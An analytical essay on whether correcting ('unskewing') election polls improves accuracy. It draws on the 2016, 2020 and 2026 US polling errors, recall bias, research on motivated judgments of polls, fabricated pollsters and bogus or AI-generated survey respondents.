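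The slope's standard error was 0.38, which gives a 95% range from about −0.3 to 1.4. At the bottom of that range, full correction would raise the typical error in this example to 6.3 points, and at the top it would cut it to 3. Distinguishing a true slope of 0.57 from one half would take about 1,600 elections. (The comparison with one half is approximate anyway, because Morris's line need not pass through zero. If August polls lean towards one party whatever happened before, some of the benefit or harm comes from that constant lean and not from the slope.)

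Morris's 14 elections are too few to show whether unskewing helps, though they do show that it can add a lot of error when it fails. They don't support the heading of this part of his article, which claims that unskewing usually increases error.

August polls also differ from the result because opinion changes in the autumn. For polls just before election day, Morris found that past errors were an even worse guide, and that the error had some tendency to reverse. In 2022, past errors suggested that polls would overstate Democrats by 3 points. The polls instead overstated Republicans by less than 1 point, and correcting for the expected error would have increased that to more than 3. Morris (2026) recalls in *The blue wave is getting bigger* that many forecasters did add support for Republicans that year and made their predictions worse.

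### Two corrections that worked in 2020

Isakov and Kuriwaki (2020), in *Towards Principled Unskewing*, made a more careful attempt just before the 2020 election. They used Meng's formula to calculate, from the 2016 polls and results, the correlation between supporting Trump and answering polls. They then worked out what the 2020 polls in 12 battleground states would imply if that correlation, pollsters' ability to correct for it, and turnout were all about the same as in 2016. Because few pollsters publish their weights, they had to approximate the effect of weighting, which they did in two ways.

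Kuriwaki told Coronell Uribe (2020), in *Harvard Researchers Warn 2016 Polling Mistakes Serve as a 'Cautionary Tale'*, that the 2016 polls had made similar errors about Trump and other Republican candidates. A sampling problem would explain this pattern, and pollsters might not have fixed it, which was a reason to expect the errors to recur. Many people thought that voters had been too embarrassed to tell pollsters they supported Trump, but that would not explain the errors about other Republicans.

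In the median state, their models raised Trump's share of the two-party vote by about 1 point, which shifts the margin between the candidates by about 2 points, and doubled the uncertainty. By the rule above, this shift would help if state polls overstated Biden's lead by more than 1 point, and they overstated it by 4.0 points on average. Fortune (2020) gives two examples. FiveThirtyEight had Biden winning Wisconsin by 8.3 points and Pennsylvania by 4.7, but he won them by 0.6 and 1.2. Taking 2 points off his predicted lead would have cut the error from 7.7 points to 5.7 in Wisconsin and from 3.5 to 1.5 in Pennsylvania. Mark the Ballot confirms that the model came closer to the outcome than a simple average of battleground polls, even though at least one of its assumptions proved wrong.

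In September 2020 the United States Studies Centre (2020), at the University of Sydney, used a much simpler method. It took the polling average in each of 13 states and subtracted the error in that state's polls at the same stage of 2016. The uncorrected averages implied that Biden would win the electoral vote by 334 to 204, and the corrected ones implied 309 to 229. He won by 306 to 232.

The corrected figures had the wrong winner in three states, as many as the polls had. The correction moved North Carolina to Trump, which was right, and Wisconsin to Trump, which was wrong. Florida and Georgia were wrong before and after the correction. The electoral vote total still came out close because the corrected figures wrongly gave Biden 29 votes from Florida and Trump 26 from Georgia and Wisconsin, and these errors nearly cancelled.

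The leads are a better test. Across the 13 states, the September averages missed the certified results by an average of 4.0 points, and the corrected figures missed by 3.0. Subtracting the average 2016 error of 4.4 points from Biden's lead in every state would have reduced the average miss to 2.4. The polls' overall lean towards the Democrats carried over from 2016, but the differences in error between states mostly did not. In New Hampshire, the correction cut Biden's lead by 5.1 points to 0.4, and he won by 7.4.

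Chooi later applied the 2016 correlation to the raw data of the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, which cut the typical error in Trump's share of each state's vote from 13 points to 5. He did this after the election, and attributes the success to the correlation staying similar. All three tests apply an error from one election with Trump on the ballot to another. Isakov and Kuriwaki warned that their assumptions "may be far from reality," and doubling the uncertainty was a sound precaution whichever way the polls erred.

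### What people expected in 2026

Before the midterms, most people who expected a polling error thought the polls would again understate Republican support. *Why Polls May Be Underestimating Democratic Support* (Jones and Easley, 2026) quotes Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, who said on Fox News that October polls had usually under-sampled Republicans, by 4 points on average, and that Republicans no longer responded to polls. Many Democrats feared the same error. They saw the numbers and "braced for disappointment," according to an Atlantic article quoted in Political Wire's *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong* (2026).

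Others expected the opposite error, mainly because of recall bias in polls weighted to the 2024 presidential vote. Suppose a perfectly representative sample has 500 Trump voters and 500 Harris voters, but 10 of the Trump voters now say they voted for Harris. The pollster then counts 490 Trump voters and 510 Harris voters. Those who report a Trump vote favour Republicans by 84 points, and those who report a Harris vote favour Democrats by 95. The unweighted sample correctly shows Democrats ahead by 7.3 points. Weighting the two groups back to 500 each reduces that lead to 5.5, so misreporting by 2% of Trump voters makes the poll wrong by almost 2 points.

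In September, Morris estimated from simulations that recall bias was taking about 0.8 points off the Democrats' lead on the generic ballot. He could then test for it directly because Verasight, the firm that conducts his poll, stores the 2024 vote that each panelist reported on joining. Raw Story's *Pollster flags Trump voter phenomenon that may be causing polls to underestimate* (2026) reports that among 2,028 respondents in October, 6% of recorded Trump voters gave a different answer, and 3.2% now said they had voted for Harris, more than double the rate at which Harris voters moved to Trump. Most of those who switched disapproved of Trump, and almost all planned to vote Democratic.

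The comparison is based on 22 people who moved one way and 11 who moved the other. If both moves were equally likely, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. It was still a more direct test than Morris's August test, which had found no sign of recall bias.

*Total Recall Bias*, by Nuttycombe and Foley of State Navigate, a group that analyses state elections, estimated the effect at about 2 points, or 1 point using only Verasight's data. It cites studies from the Netherlands, Canada, France and Norway in which people's memory of their vote shifted towards the party they now preferred, especially among the least engaged voters. People who are unhappy with Trump may also wrongly say they didn't vote in 2024, which distorts the weighting in the same direction. The estimate is not independent of Morris's, because Morris sat on State Navigate's polling committee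 and both estimates relied on Verasight's panel.

Nuttycombe and Foley also questioned the target, because midterm electorates differ from presidential ones and the two expected Trump voters to stay at home in larger numbers. In polls since September that published respondents' recalled 2024 vote, it was on average only 2.2 points more Democratic than the actual result. Nuttycombe and Foley thought this gap was too small.

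There were other reasons to expect the polls to understate the Democrats. Robert Frank, a Cornell economist, suggested in Talking Points Memo in October that undecided voters would turn against Trump's party because nearly everyone they knew disapproved of him. If the 8% who were undecided split six to two for the Democrats instead of evenly, the Democrats' lead would grow by 4 points. Morris also noted that the Democrats led by 11 points in a YouGov poll that named the candidates in each district, compared with 8 in another YouGov poll that asked the standard generic question.

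Election analyst Sean Trende could see reasons for the polls to err in either direction, according to Political Wire's *What Might a Polling Miss Look Like?* (2026). Pollsters might still be undercounting Republicans, or they might have overcorrected for their errors in 2016, 2020 and 2024 or relied too heavily on 2024 turnout.

### How each correction would have done

In the last three weeks of the campaign, the generic-ballot polls had the Democrats ahead by about 9 points. On November 13, with some votes still uncounted, *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) projected that they would win the national House vote by about 14 points, which meant the polls had understated their lead by about 5.

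| Correction to the polling average | Democratic lead | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| Johnson: 4 points towards Republicans | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Average miss of the previous four elections: 1.4 points towards Republicans | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Morris in September: 0.8 points towards Democrats | 9.8 | 4.2 |
| State Navigate, cautious estimate: 1 point towards Democrats | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| State Navigate, main estimate: 2 points towards Democrats | 11.0 | 3.0 |
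| Frank: 4 points towards Democrats | 13.0 | 1.0 |

The third row averages the national polls' errors in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections and the errors across all offices in the 2018 and 2022 midterms. The table treats Johnson's 4 points as an error in the lead.

With an error of 5 points, any correction towards the Democrats of less than 10 points would have helped. How well a correction does in the table therefore depends more on its size than on the evidence behind it. Frank's correction did best, although he based it only on a hypothetical split of the undecided vote. State Navigate and Morris had data, but their corrections would have removed between a sixth and two fifths of the error.

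Late decisions by undecided voters can't have been the whole explanation. In the Texas Senate race, the final RealClearPolling average had the Democrat, James Talarico, ahead of Ken Paxton by 49.1% to 46.5%. Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, reported the next day that Talarico led the count by 55.1% to 43.0%. If every voter not already committed to one of the two had chosen Talarico, he would have led by 7 points, but he led by 12, and Paxton's share was 3.5 points below his polling average. In all eight races for which Stevenson gives both candidates' shares, the Republican finished below the polling average, by a mean of 2.3 points. Undecided voters alone can't cause that. Either some people whom the polls had counted as Republican voters stayed at home or changed their minds, or the polls had counted too many Republican voters to begin with. Stevenson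 chose these races because the polls had missed badly, so they aren't typical.

### A great night or a large miss

Two days after the election, The Guardian reported that experts were celebrating a "great night" for the polls, according to Political Wire's *Polling Experts Hail ‘Great Night’* (2026). The day after the election, the Axios journalist Rothschild (2026) had called it a major polling miss in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*. Kellner (2026) wrote in *Where America’s pollsters got the mid-terms wrong* that the gap between forecast and result was the largest in any presidential or midterm election this century.

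The experts used a different measure from Rothschild and Kellner. They asked whether the polls had pointed to a Democratic wave, which they had. Morris's and Silver's forecasts, which rely heavily on polls, also gave the Democrats a 79% and an 82% chance of winning the Senate, and they won it. Rothschild and Kellner compared the national lead in the polls with the national result. Rothschild found a gap of about 4 points, based on a count that then pointed to a 13-point Democratic win. Kellner later put the gap at 5 points.

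Morris used a third measure, which covered the generic ballot and the individual races with at least 95% of votes counted. Across these, Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points. The usual miss since 1998 is about 2.8 points in either direction. That made 2026 the fourth-largest miss in his data, after 2020, 1998 and 2016. In *How the polls underestimated the Democrats*, Morris and Nir (2026) reject the claim that it was the worst ever.

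The polls could miss by 5 points and still name so many winners correctly because the side that was already ahead did better than they predicted. A Democrat who leads by 9 points in the polls still wins after gaining another 5. With an error in that direction, polls could name the wrong winner only where a Republican led narrowly. This happened in South Carolina's Senate race and in the Texas governor's race, where the average had Greg Abbott ahead by 2.3 points and he trailed by 7.1 in the count. If the same error had favoured the Republicans, the Democrats would have won the national vote by about 4 points, several Senate seats would probably have gone the other way, and people would have remembered 2026 as a disaster for the polls.

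Counting correct winners is therefore a poor way to judge whether an average needs a correction. The errors were unusually consistent in direction. Democrats beat their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races, and by similar amounts on average for the Senate, the House and governorships (3.3, 3.3 and 3.2 points). Keeter compared three polling averages with the results of 27 Senate and governor's races and the House vote, and also concluded that polls had the direction of the results right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage.

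The miss was large, but past national polling errors imply a 95% margin of about 5 points, which just about covers it. A reader who allowed for that much error in either direction did not need to know in advance which way the polls would err.

### Right direction, wrong cause?

After the election, Morris wrote that he "didn't expect to be quite this right." He thought most of the miss came from pollsters reaching the right people but misjudging which of them would vote, rather than from recall bias, and that the likely-voter models that relied most on people's voting history did worst.

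His evidence compares his own polls with The Voter Poll, a large survey of people who voted. Although his poll weights all adults to the 2024 result, the respondents who said they would definitely vote in 2026 had backed Harris by 5.2 points, close to her lead of about 5 among actual voters in The Voter Poll. His definite voters preferred the Democrats by 15.2 points in September and October, close to the expected result of 14.

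Morris's polls don't seem to have had the unusually loyal Trump voters that recall bias should have produced. In his last poll, 9% of the Trump voters who would definitely vote backed Democrats for the House. The Voter Poll's figure for the electorate was 7%, a difference within the margin of error.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because The Voter Poll also asks people how they voted in 2024. If the same people hide a Trump vote from both surveys, the two will agree and the bias won't show. Morris concedes that his check would also miss Trump voters who had switched to the Democrats and stopped answering surveys. It also covers only one firm's samples, which may have been better than most. It does show that a poll could contain roughly the right voters and still get the result wrong, depending on how the pollster chose among them.

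The Voter Poll's other figures show how much that choice could matter. People who had voted for Trump in 2024 backed Republicans by 84 points, those who had voted for Harris backed Democrats by 95, and those who had not voted in 2024 backed Democrats by 46. If the last group made up a tenth of the electorate (an invented figure), the Democratic lead depends on the mix of the other two as follows:

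| How the 2026 voters had voted in 2024 | Democratic lead |
|---|---|
| Trump by 1.5, as in the 2024 election | 8.3 |
| Harris by 0.7, the average poll's shift since 2024 | 10.1 |
| Harris by 5, as in The Voter Poll | 13.6 |

The second row applies State Navigate's average shift of 2.2 points to the national result. That row differs from the last by 3.5 points, or about 70% of the error. This calculation is rough because State Navigate's figure mixes state and national polls, and only about half of the autumn's polls published a recalled vote. It still suggests that the wrong mix of voters could account for most of the error, even if people's memories were unbiased.

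Critics often confuse two ways of weighting by past vote. Morris weighted all adults to the 2024 result and then let some drop out as unlikely voters, which gave him an electorate that favoured Harris by 5 points. Weighting the likely voters to match the 2024 result would have removed that shift. Morris and Nir still defend weighting by past vote, and the first method holds up much better against the evidence from 2026 than the second.

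In 2024, detailed turnout models were a slightly better guide than people's own statements about whether they would vote. In 2026, taking people at their word when they said they would definitely vote seems to have worked better. A pollster who copied the most successful method from the previous election could easily have made their 2026 poll less accurate.

Kellner, a veteran British pollster, has another explanation. He thinks the polls sampled unrepresentative young people and underestimated Black and Asian voters' support for the Democrats. Polls that published figures by age had the Democrats ahead by about 20 points among voters under 30, while a New York Times analysis of 25,000 voters had them ahead by 41. If under-30s were 12% of voters, that gap accounts for 2.5 points of the error in the national lead, or half of it. Among Black voters, the polls had the Democrats ahead by about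 65 points and the analysis had them ahead by 80. Kellner estimates that minority voters account for about 2 points of the national error. The two effects can't simply be added, because some of the young voters were Black or Asian.

The pattern across states gives Kellner some support. The polls missed by 7 points or more in the Senate races in Texas, Georgia and the Carolinas, which have large Black or Hispanic populations, and by about 4 in Iowa. But AtlasIntel's poll is harder to explain. Kellner writes that its figures for young voters were about right and that, like other polls, it understated minority voters, so it should have understated the Democrats' lead by about 2 points. Its final poll had them ahead by 14.1, almost exactly right, so it must have had another error in the opposite direction.

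Kellner's figures identify the groups in which the error appeared but not its cause, so they don't rule out Morris's explanation either. A turnout model based on voting history removes many young people who rarely vote. If those people were unusually Democratic in 2026, the young people left in the poll would look too Republican. We would need the firms' interview data from before and after they applied their likely-voter models to tell whether they started with a bad sample of young voters or removed the wrong ones.

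Johnson was partly right about the cause of polling error but wrong about its direction. Keeter reports that Democratic supporters were more likely to take pre-election surveys. But pollsters knew this and had already weighted their results to correct for it, so moving the published results another 4 points towards the Republicans would have corrected for it twice.

Several people had raised the turnout problem in advance. Strength In Numbers' *Likely voters lean more Democratic for November's midterms* (2026) reported in July that the people most likely to vote were more Democratic than the rest, unlike in most recent elections. Rothschild cites an October Washington Post analysis that warned that polls calibrated to the 2024 electorate would understate Democratic support if turnout among Trump voters collapsed. Trende had mentioned the problem as one of his possible stories.

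In an earlier test, Virginia's 2025 election for governor, polls that reported how respondents recalled voting in 2024 matched the state's 2024 result on average. But the exit poll found that the people who voted in 2025 had backed Harris by 11.7 points, a margin about 6 points more Democratic than that result. State Navigate chose its party targets from other sources, and its recalled vote came within 0.3 points of the exit poll's. Morris told Krugman, in *After the Dem Sweep*, that pollsters who weighted to the 2024 electorate underestimated Democrats more than other pollsters did in the 2025 elections.

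This argument was better evidence than a run of past misses, because it concerned a particular method and had recently passed a test. It indicated the direction of the error but not its size. A pollster who accepted it still had to guess how much more Democratic the 2026 electorate would be than the 2024 one, and each point of that guess moved the lead by about 0.8 points. The average poll allowed for a shift of 2.2 points, while The Voter Poll suggests the actual shift was about 6.5.

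## When is it worth examining a poll's method?

In 2026, some people warned that pollsters were relying too heavily on the 2024 electorate. They looked at the method first and worked out which way it would skew the results. Critics of polls more often look for a fault after seeing a result they dislike.

### Judging the method by the result

Kuru, Pasek and Traugott (2017), in *Motivated Reasoning in the Perceived Credibility of Public Opinion Polls*, had a national sample of 1,211 American adults read reports of two polls, one on gun control and one on abortion, and rate their credibility. The researchers randomly varied whether the majority supported or opposed the policy, whether the report came from Fox News or MSNBC, and whether it described the poll's methods in detail or not at all. People found a poll less credible when the majority disagreed with them. The news source made no difference.

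Madson and Hillygus (2019) measured this effect in *All the Best Polls Agree with Me*. In April 2017 they recruited 600 people through an online marketplace for small jobs and showed them a supposed Gallup poll on whether immigrants from Muslim countries should have to register with the government. One version had 61% in favour and 34% against, another reversed those figures, and a third had 48% in favour and 47% against. All three versions had the same description of the poll's methods. People then rated the poll from 1 to 5 for accuracy, trustworthiness and informativeness. When there was a clear majority, people who agreed with it rated the poll about 0.6 to 0.9 points higher on average than people who disagreed. When the result was nearly tied, the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly.

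Madson and Hillygus ran their second experiment in October 2016, with 1,448 participants in a national survey. Half saw a poll with Hillary Clinton ahead of Trump by 51% to 42%, and half saw one with her ahead by 47% to 46%. Clinton's supporters rated the first poll about 0.9 points higher than Trump's supporters did, and again the two groups barely differed on the close one. Madson and Hillygus left out a version with Trump far ahead because no real poll showed that at the time, so we can't tell from this experiment how Clinton's supporters would have treated one. In *Public Perceptions of Poll Results Don't Necessarily Depend on Data Quality*, Traugott (2024) reports similar results from Mexico and England and attributes unskewing to the same habit.

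Doubting a surprising poll can be reasonable. If good evidence shows a candidate 5 points ahead, a poll showing her 15 points behind is more likely to be faulty than one showing her 4 points ahead. Someone whose friends all oppose a policy might sincerely expect most of the country to oppose it. But in these experiments, two groups reached opposite conclusions about the same poll, so at least one group was relying on a poor guide.

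Knowing more about politics did not clearly reduce the bias. Kuru and colleagues found that the bias was stronger among people who knew a lot about politics. Madson and Hillygus found no such difference, perhaps because nearly everyone in their first study knew a lot. None of these experiments measured knowledge of statistics. Information about methods was more promising. The 2017 experiment gave some evidence that describing the methods in detail reduced the bias. A follow-up by the same researchers, *When Polls Disagree*, found less bias when people saw polls that differed in quality.

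In *Using Experimental Vignettes in Telephone Surveys*, Holbrook, Lavrakas and colleagues (2025) analysed experiments on how people use information about a poll's methods. Between 1997 and 2000, interviewers in Ohio described an imaginary poll to about 2,100 people, varying its sample size, participation rate, sponsor, polling organization and way of finding respondents. Going from the worst methods to the best raised people's rating of the poll's accuracy by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is indistinguishable from zero. Agreeing with the result raised the rating by 0.04 and increased by about half the odds that people wanted politicians to consider the poll.

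College graduates sometimes took the methods into account. If the result contradicted their opinion and they heard it before the methods, the best methods raised their rating by 0.33. If they heard about the methods first, the quality of the methods made no significant difference. The 0.33 estimate comes from only 133 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it suggests that people who are able to judge a poll's methods do so mainly when they already dislike the result.

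Even correct criticism biases an average when it is applied only to polls that favour one side. Suppose 20 polls have the Democrat ahead by 4 points on average, with the ten highest averaging 7 and the ten lowest averaging 1. Half the polls in each group have a fault that makes them less reliable but doesn't favour either side. A Republican examines only the high polls and drops the five faulty ones. The remaining 15 polls average (5 × 7 + 10 × 1)/15, or 3 points, so his five correct objections have moved the average a point in his favour.

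### Why there is always something to object to

Suppose a pollster makes six disputable choices, such as where to find respondents, which party target to use and how to treat undecided voters. Assume that for each choice, a reasonable alternative would have been equally likely to help either party. The chance that at least one choice hurt the Republican is 1 − (1/2)⁶, or 98%. The chance is the same for the Democrat, and about 97% of such polls would give both sides something to complain about.

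A determined critic therefore learns almost nothing from finding a fault. Suppose he thinks 20% of polls are poor, and that a poor poll has 12 disputable choices while a good one has six. He will find a choice that hurt his side in 98.4% of the good polls and 99.98% of the poor ones. After finding one, he should still put the chance that the poll is poor at about 20%.

Now suppose he asks one question, chosen before he sees any results, that half of poor polls fail but only a tenth of good ones do. The question is useful because most good polls pass it, so a failure raises the chance that a poll is poor from 20% to 56%.

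Critics who always find fault with a poll can still attract a following. Chambers said in an interview that Republicans and Tea Party supporters had phoned to tell him his recalculated polls had given them "a boost of confidence" (quoted in Taylor, *Line of the Day, "Unskewed" Edition*).

### Education in the state polls of 2016

Some faults in a poll's method are worth finding, such as a failure to weight on education. AAPOR's review of the 2016 election found that many state polls had not done this, which left them with too many college graduates, who were more likely to support Clinton.

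An excess of graduates in a sample shifts a candidate's lead by the size of the excess multiplied by the difference between the candidate's lead among graduates and among everyone else. Suppose graduates make up 50% of a sample but 40% of the electorate. If graduates prefer the Democrat by 10 points and everyone else prefers the Republican by 10, the sample shows a tie, while the electorate prefers the Republican by 2. If the two groups' leads differ by only 2 points instead of 20, the same excess shifts the overall lead by just 0.2 points.

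A firm could therefore leave education out of its weighting for years with little harm to its accuracy, until graduates and other voters began to vote more differently. Silver's ratings rely mainly on past accuracy, so they could not have detected the problem in advance. Readers could have found it in the pollsters' own descriptions, since a methods statement usually lists the weighting variables and a poll's tables may show how graduates and other people plan to vote.

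An aggregator could also have used this criticism without discarding any polls. If half the polls in a state did not weight on education, and this made them 2 points too favourable to Clinton, the average of all the state's polls would be 1 point too favourable to her. Correcting only that half would remove the error from the average.

Critics were right that failing to weight on education was a fault in 2016 state polls, but correcting it would not have removed most of those polls' 3.3-point error. The errors grew in 2020 even though more firms weighted on education.

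### Polls that nobody conducted

A polling average treats every poll as evidence about voters, even if it is weak evidence. An invented poll is no evidence at all.

Weissman (2014), an emeritus professor at the University of Illinois, described two early cases. In 2009 Silver's blog, FiveThirtyEight, suggested that a firm called Strategic Vision might be making up its data, because the last digits of its percentages (the 7 in 47%, for example) were less evenly spread than expected. Silver mostly leaves a pollster's weighting choices alone, but here he was asking whether the firm had interviewed anyone. Others objected that real polls need not produce evenly spread digits. Weissman and his colleagues dropped the assumption of an even spread, analysed the numbers with a technique that breaks a pattern into regular cycles, and still found them very strange.

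In 2010 a political consultant noticed oddities in the results of Research 2000, which polled for the liberal website Daily Kos. Weissman and colleagues used fairly simple statistics to conclude that the published results could not accurately represent real polls. Gallup reported that the firm denied fabricating them.

Several more cases came to light in 2026. In August a previously unknown company, Median Strategies, published at least three invented polls. One showed Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, about 12 points ahead, and her campaign shared it on social media. The main aggregators left these polls out. ABC News' *Fake polling from mysterious company highlights danger of unvetted election surveys* (2026) reports that The New York Times and FiftyPlusOne had asked the company for basic information, such as who ran it, and got no reply. Radcliffe, FiftyPlusOne's head of research,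 admitted that a forger who gave plausible answers might have got through.

A firm called Wedgewood Polls appeared in June, and the Times cited about 15 of its polls before October, according to *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* (Greene, 2026). Wedgewood told the Times who its pollsters were, how they drew and weighted their samples, and where the money came from. Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026) write in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data* that they had reviewed Wedgewood's methods statement and confirmed that one of the two people it named had worked in polling. Wedgewood sent them raw data on October 15. When they asked it about their investigation five days later, it announced that it had invented nearly everything as an experiment.

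The usual adjustments offer little protection against a careful forger. Fake polls made by adding a little random noise to the current average will have no house effect, and the forger will probably earn a respectable rating after the election. These polls barely move the average, but they make it look better supported than it is. A fake poll with a surprising result does more damage, especially where there are few real polls. If it is 15 points away from the average of the other polls, it moves a plain average of 20 polls by 0.75 points and an average of three by 5 points.

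A poll can also affect the campaign directly. In late June, a Wedgewood poll put Mallory McMorrow, a candidate in a Michigan Democratic primary, in single digits. According to Greenwood (2026), in *'It's Misinformation'*, she said her fundraising then "dried up" and reporters began asking whether she would leave the race. She dropped out before the vote, though nobody can say how much the poll contributed.

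Polls are also getting easier to fake. In *A troubling trend of fake polls*, Morris (2026) points out that AI tools can produce a convincing press release and a full set of tables, and that people can profit from a false poll by betting on anonymous prediction markets.

The Public Sentiment Institute, a small polling firm, interviewed people but changed some of their answers. Its poll of Florida's Republican primary for governor had Jay Collins in the twenties. The firm thought this was too high, so it moved some of his supporters who resembled James Fishback's voters towards Fishback. Collins finished in the mid-twenties, as the original answers had suggested, and Fishback got 10%. The firm had unskewed its own poll, turning a roughly correct figure for Collins into a wrong one. FiftyPlusOne's *Suspending two pollsters* also reports that Fishback's campaign had paid the firm $1,575 in June,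 which the firm did not disclose.

### Bogus respondents and answers from AI

A real poll can also include people who aren't who they claim to be, or who answer without reading the questions. The risk is greatest in opt-in panels, whose members often answer for money. Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud* cites Pew's finding that 4% to 7% of respondents in opt-in polls are bogus.

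Bogus respondents who answered at random would have little effect on an election poll. If they made up 5% of the sample, a true lead of 6 points would become 5.7. But Pew Research Center's *Assessing the risks to online polls from bogus respondents* (2020), which drew on more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources, found that bogus respondents tend to "approve" of everything. If 40% of real respondents approve of a president and 60% disapprove, a sample in which 5% are bogus respondents who always approve would show 43% and 57%, narrowing the gap from 20 points to 14.

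The effect is largest for rare opinions. In one opt-in poll, 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (Keeter, 2024) examined that poll. Pew's own survey, which recruited people at random by mail, found 3%. If bogus respondents caused the whole difference, and all of them agreed with the statement, they would have made up about 17.5% of the young people in the opt-in sample. That share is well above the usual one for a whole poll, which fits Pew's finding that the problem is worse among young people.

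Averaging can't remove the error from bogus respondents if many firms buy respondents from similar panels, so it is worth examining how pollsters screen them. But demanding a screen that sounds sensible can make results less accurate. In November 2024, Pew ran an opt-in survey of 11,114 people and tried three ways of removing bogus respondents: trap questions to catch inattentive people, a commercial screening system, and a check against the list of registered voters. Mercer (2026) reports in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* that the voter-list check increased error because it also removed genuine respondents.

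Dimock warned in October 2026 that fake respondents, including networks of automated accounts that use AI, had become more sophisticated and harder to eliminate. A sensible answer to an open question used to be one way to tell a person from a simple bot, but an AI program can write one too.

Some firms have replaced respondents with AI. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, tested "digital twins," AI models that answer in place of particular people, and found that they estimated public opinion poorly. The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Earlier that year, Kennedy, of Pew, had said that AI-generated polls can stereotype groups and understate disagreement, according to *Pew Research warns AI generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). If several firms use the same AI model, their polls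 will share its mistakes and may agree closely for reasons unrelated to voters. An aggregator would have to know how the firms got their answers, because this agreement would make the published results look reliable.

### Races with one or two polls

Good polls have become more expensive, so there are fewer of them relative to cheap opt-in polls. Dimock writes that some states and localities have no reliable polling. Averaging doesn't help much when only a few polls are available.

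The table uses the earlier estimates for Senate races, in which the shared error has a standard deviation of 5.3 points and individual polls vary around it with a standard deviation of 5.6. The last column shows how much a plain average changes when someone correctly removes a 4-point error from one poll.

| Polls of the race | Typical error of the average | Effect of correcting one poll |
|---|---|---|
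| 1 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 5.4 | 0.2 |

Examining a poll's method is more useful when there are few polls. Correcting a four-point error in one poll changes an average of two polls by two points, but an average of 20 by only a fifth of a point. The sponsor also matters more when there are only two polls, because a campaign's own poll may be half of the evidence. Will Davis, who runs election data analysis at The New York Times, said in Columbia Journalism Review's *What to Do When Polls Are Weird* (2026) that one of the first things his team checks is whether a poll is aligned with a partisan cause.

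Primaries have few polls and low turnout, and pollsters can't use party to predict how people will choose between candidates of the same party. In Michigan's 2026 Democratic Senate primary, polls had Abdul El-Sayed winning by double digits, and he won narrowly. Examining a poll's method helps here only if the critic can estimate how much a fault changed the result. Morris could do this for the Wisconsin primary only because he had a pollster's interviews. A reader who has only two published results will often do better to allow for a very large error.

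### Do ratings and transparency pick out good polls?

There is only modest evidence that readers can recognise good methods before an election. Transparent firms were somewhat more accurate in 538's data, but most major choices of method had little relationship to error in 2024. Morris told Columbia Journalism Review that accuracy now depends much less on how pollsters select and contact people than on how they correct for those who don't respond. Even when a pollster describes that correction, readers can't check whether it works.

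Disclosing a poll's methods is useful mainly because it takes effort and lets other people check the work, but it doesn't prove that the poll is good. Wedgewood's methods statement, for example, satisfied two experienced teams.

After the 2026 midterms, Newsweek's *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared five firms' final polls of six close Senate races. VoteHub, an election-data site, graded the firms based partly on their past accuracy.

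| Firm | Grade | Races polled | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena | A | 6 | 2.10 |
| AtlasIntel | B | 6 | 2.42 |
| YouGov | B | 5 | 3.98 |
| InsiderAdvantage | A | 4 | 4.88 |
| Emerson | B | 4 | 7.15 |

The two firms with an A came first and fourth. Five firms are too few to test a rating system, and Newsweek left out every firm graded below C, so the comparison can't show whether the grades identify bad pollsters.

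The order of the top firms means very little. In the three races that the first four firms all polled (Ohio, Iowa and Kansas), AtlasIntel's average error was 1.4 points and the Times's was 1.5, which reverses their positions. The Times polls had an average margin of error of about 4.4 points on a candidate's share. Unless weighting had reduced it, sampling error that large would make even an unbiased poll miss the lead by about 3.6 points on average, so a score of 2.1 probably involved some luck.

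The firms also polled in different places and at different times. Each of the top three had its largest miss in Texas, which was not among InsiderAdvantage's four races. InsiderAdvantage finished its Kansas poll nearly three weeks before the election, while the other firms polled there in the last week or so, so some of its 6.5-point error may reflect a real change in opinion.

A firm's errors in four or six races may also share one cause, so the races don't count as that many separate tests. YouGov and InsiderAdvantage understated the Democrat in every race they polled, which could happen if a firm used the same wrong assumption about turnout everywhere. In a year when most polls leaned towards Republicans, a firm that usually leans towards Democrats would rank highly without having better methods. AtlasIntel's result is more impressive because its errors nearly cancelled across the six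 races in 2026 and it had almost no bias in 2024, when most firms leaned towards Democrats. Still, two elections are a short record, and AtlasIntel missed Texas by 6.2 points.

The comparison gives some support to averaging. Across the first four firms, the typical poll missed by 3.2 points. An average of their polls in each race would have missed by about 2.5, slightly more than the best two firms did. Including Emerson's polls would probably have made that average worse, since every miss of more than 5 points in the comparison understated the Democrat. But nobody could have known beforehand to leave Emerson out.

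### What makes a criticism useful

The useful criticisms did not depend on whose candidate was ahead. FiftyPlusOne publishes its standards and asks new firms about their methods before using their polls. The Public Sentiment Institute, by contrast, changed its respondents' answers because it had seen the result. Committing to a rule in advance prevents people from looking for faults only in polls they dislike. Reading about the methods first may not be enough, because the graduates in Ohio who did so made little use of them.

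The rule also has to cover every poll. A critic who objects to too many graduates in one poll should check the others, including those with results he likes, or he will move the average as the Republican did by dropping five high polls. Covering every poll isn't sufficient, though, since Chambers recalculated all the national polls in the same way and was still wrong.

He also said how many points his correction was worth, but he had no independent evidence that the number was right. In 2016, a critic could estimate the size of the correction for education from the share of graduates in the electorate and the difference between how graduates and non-graduates voted. The recall-bias warnings of 2026 relied on respondents' recorded votes. They explained at most part of the error, but they included an estimate that others could check. If a critic knows only the direction of the error, a small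 correction is safer than a large one.

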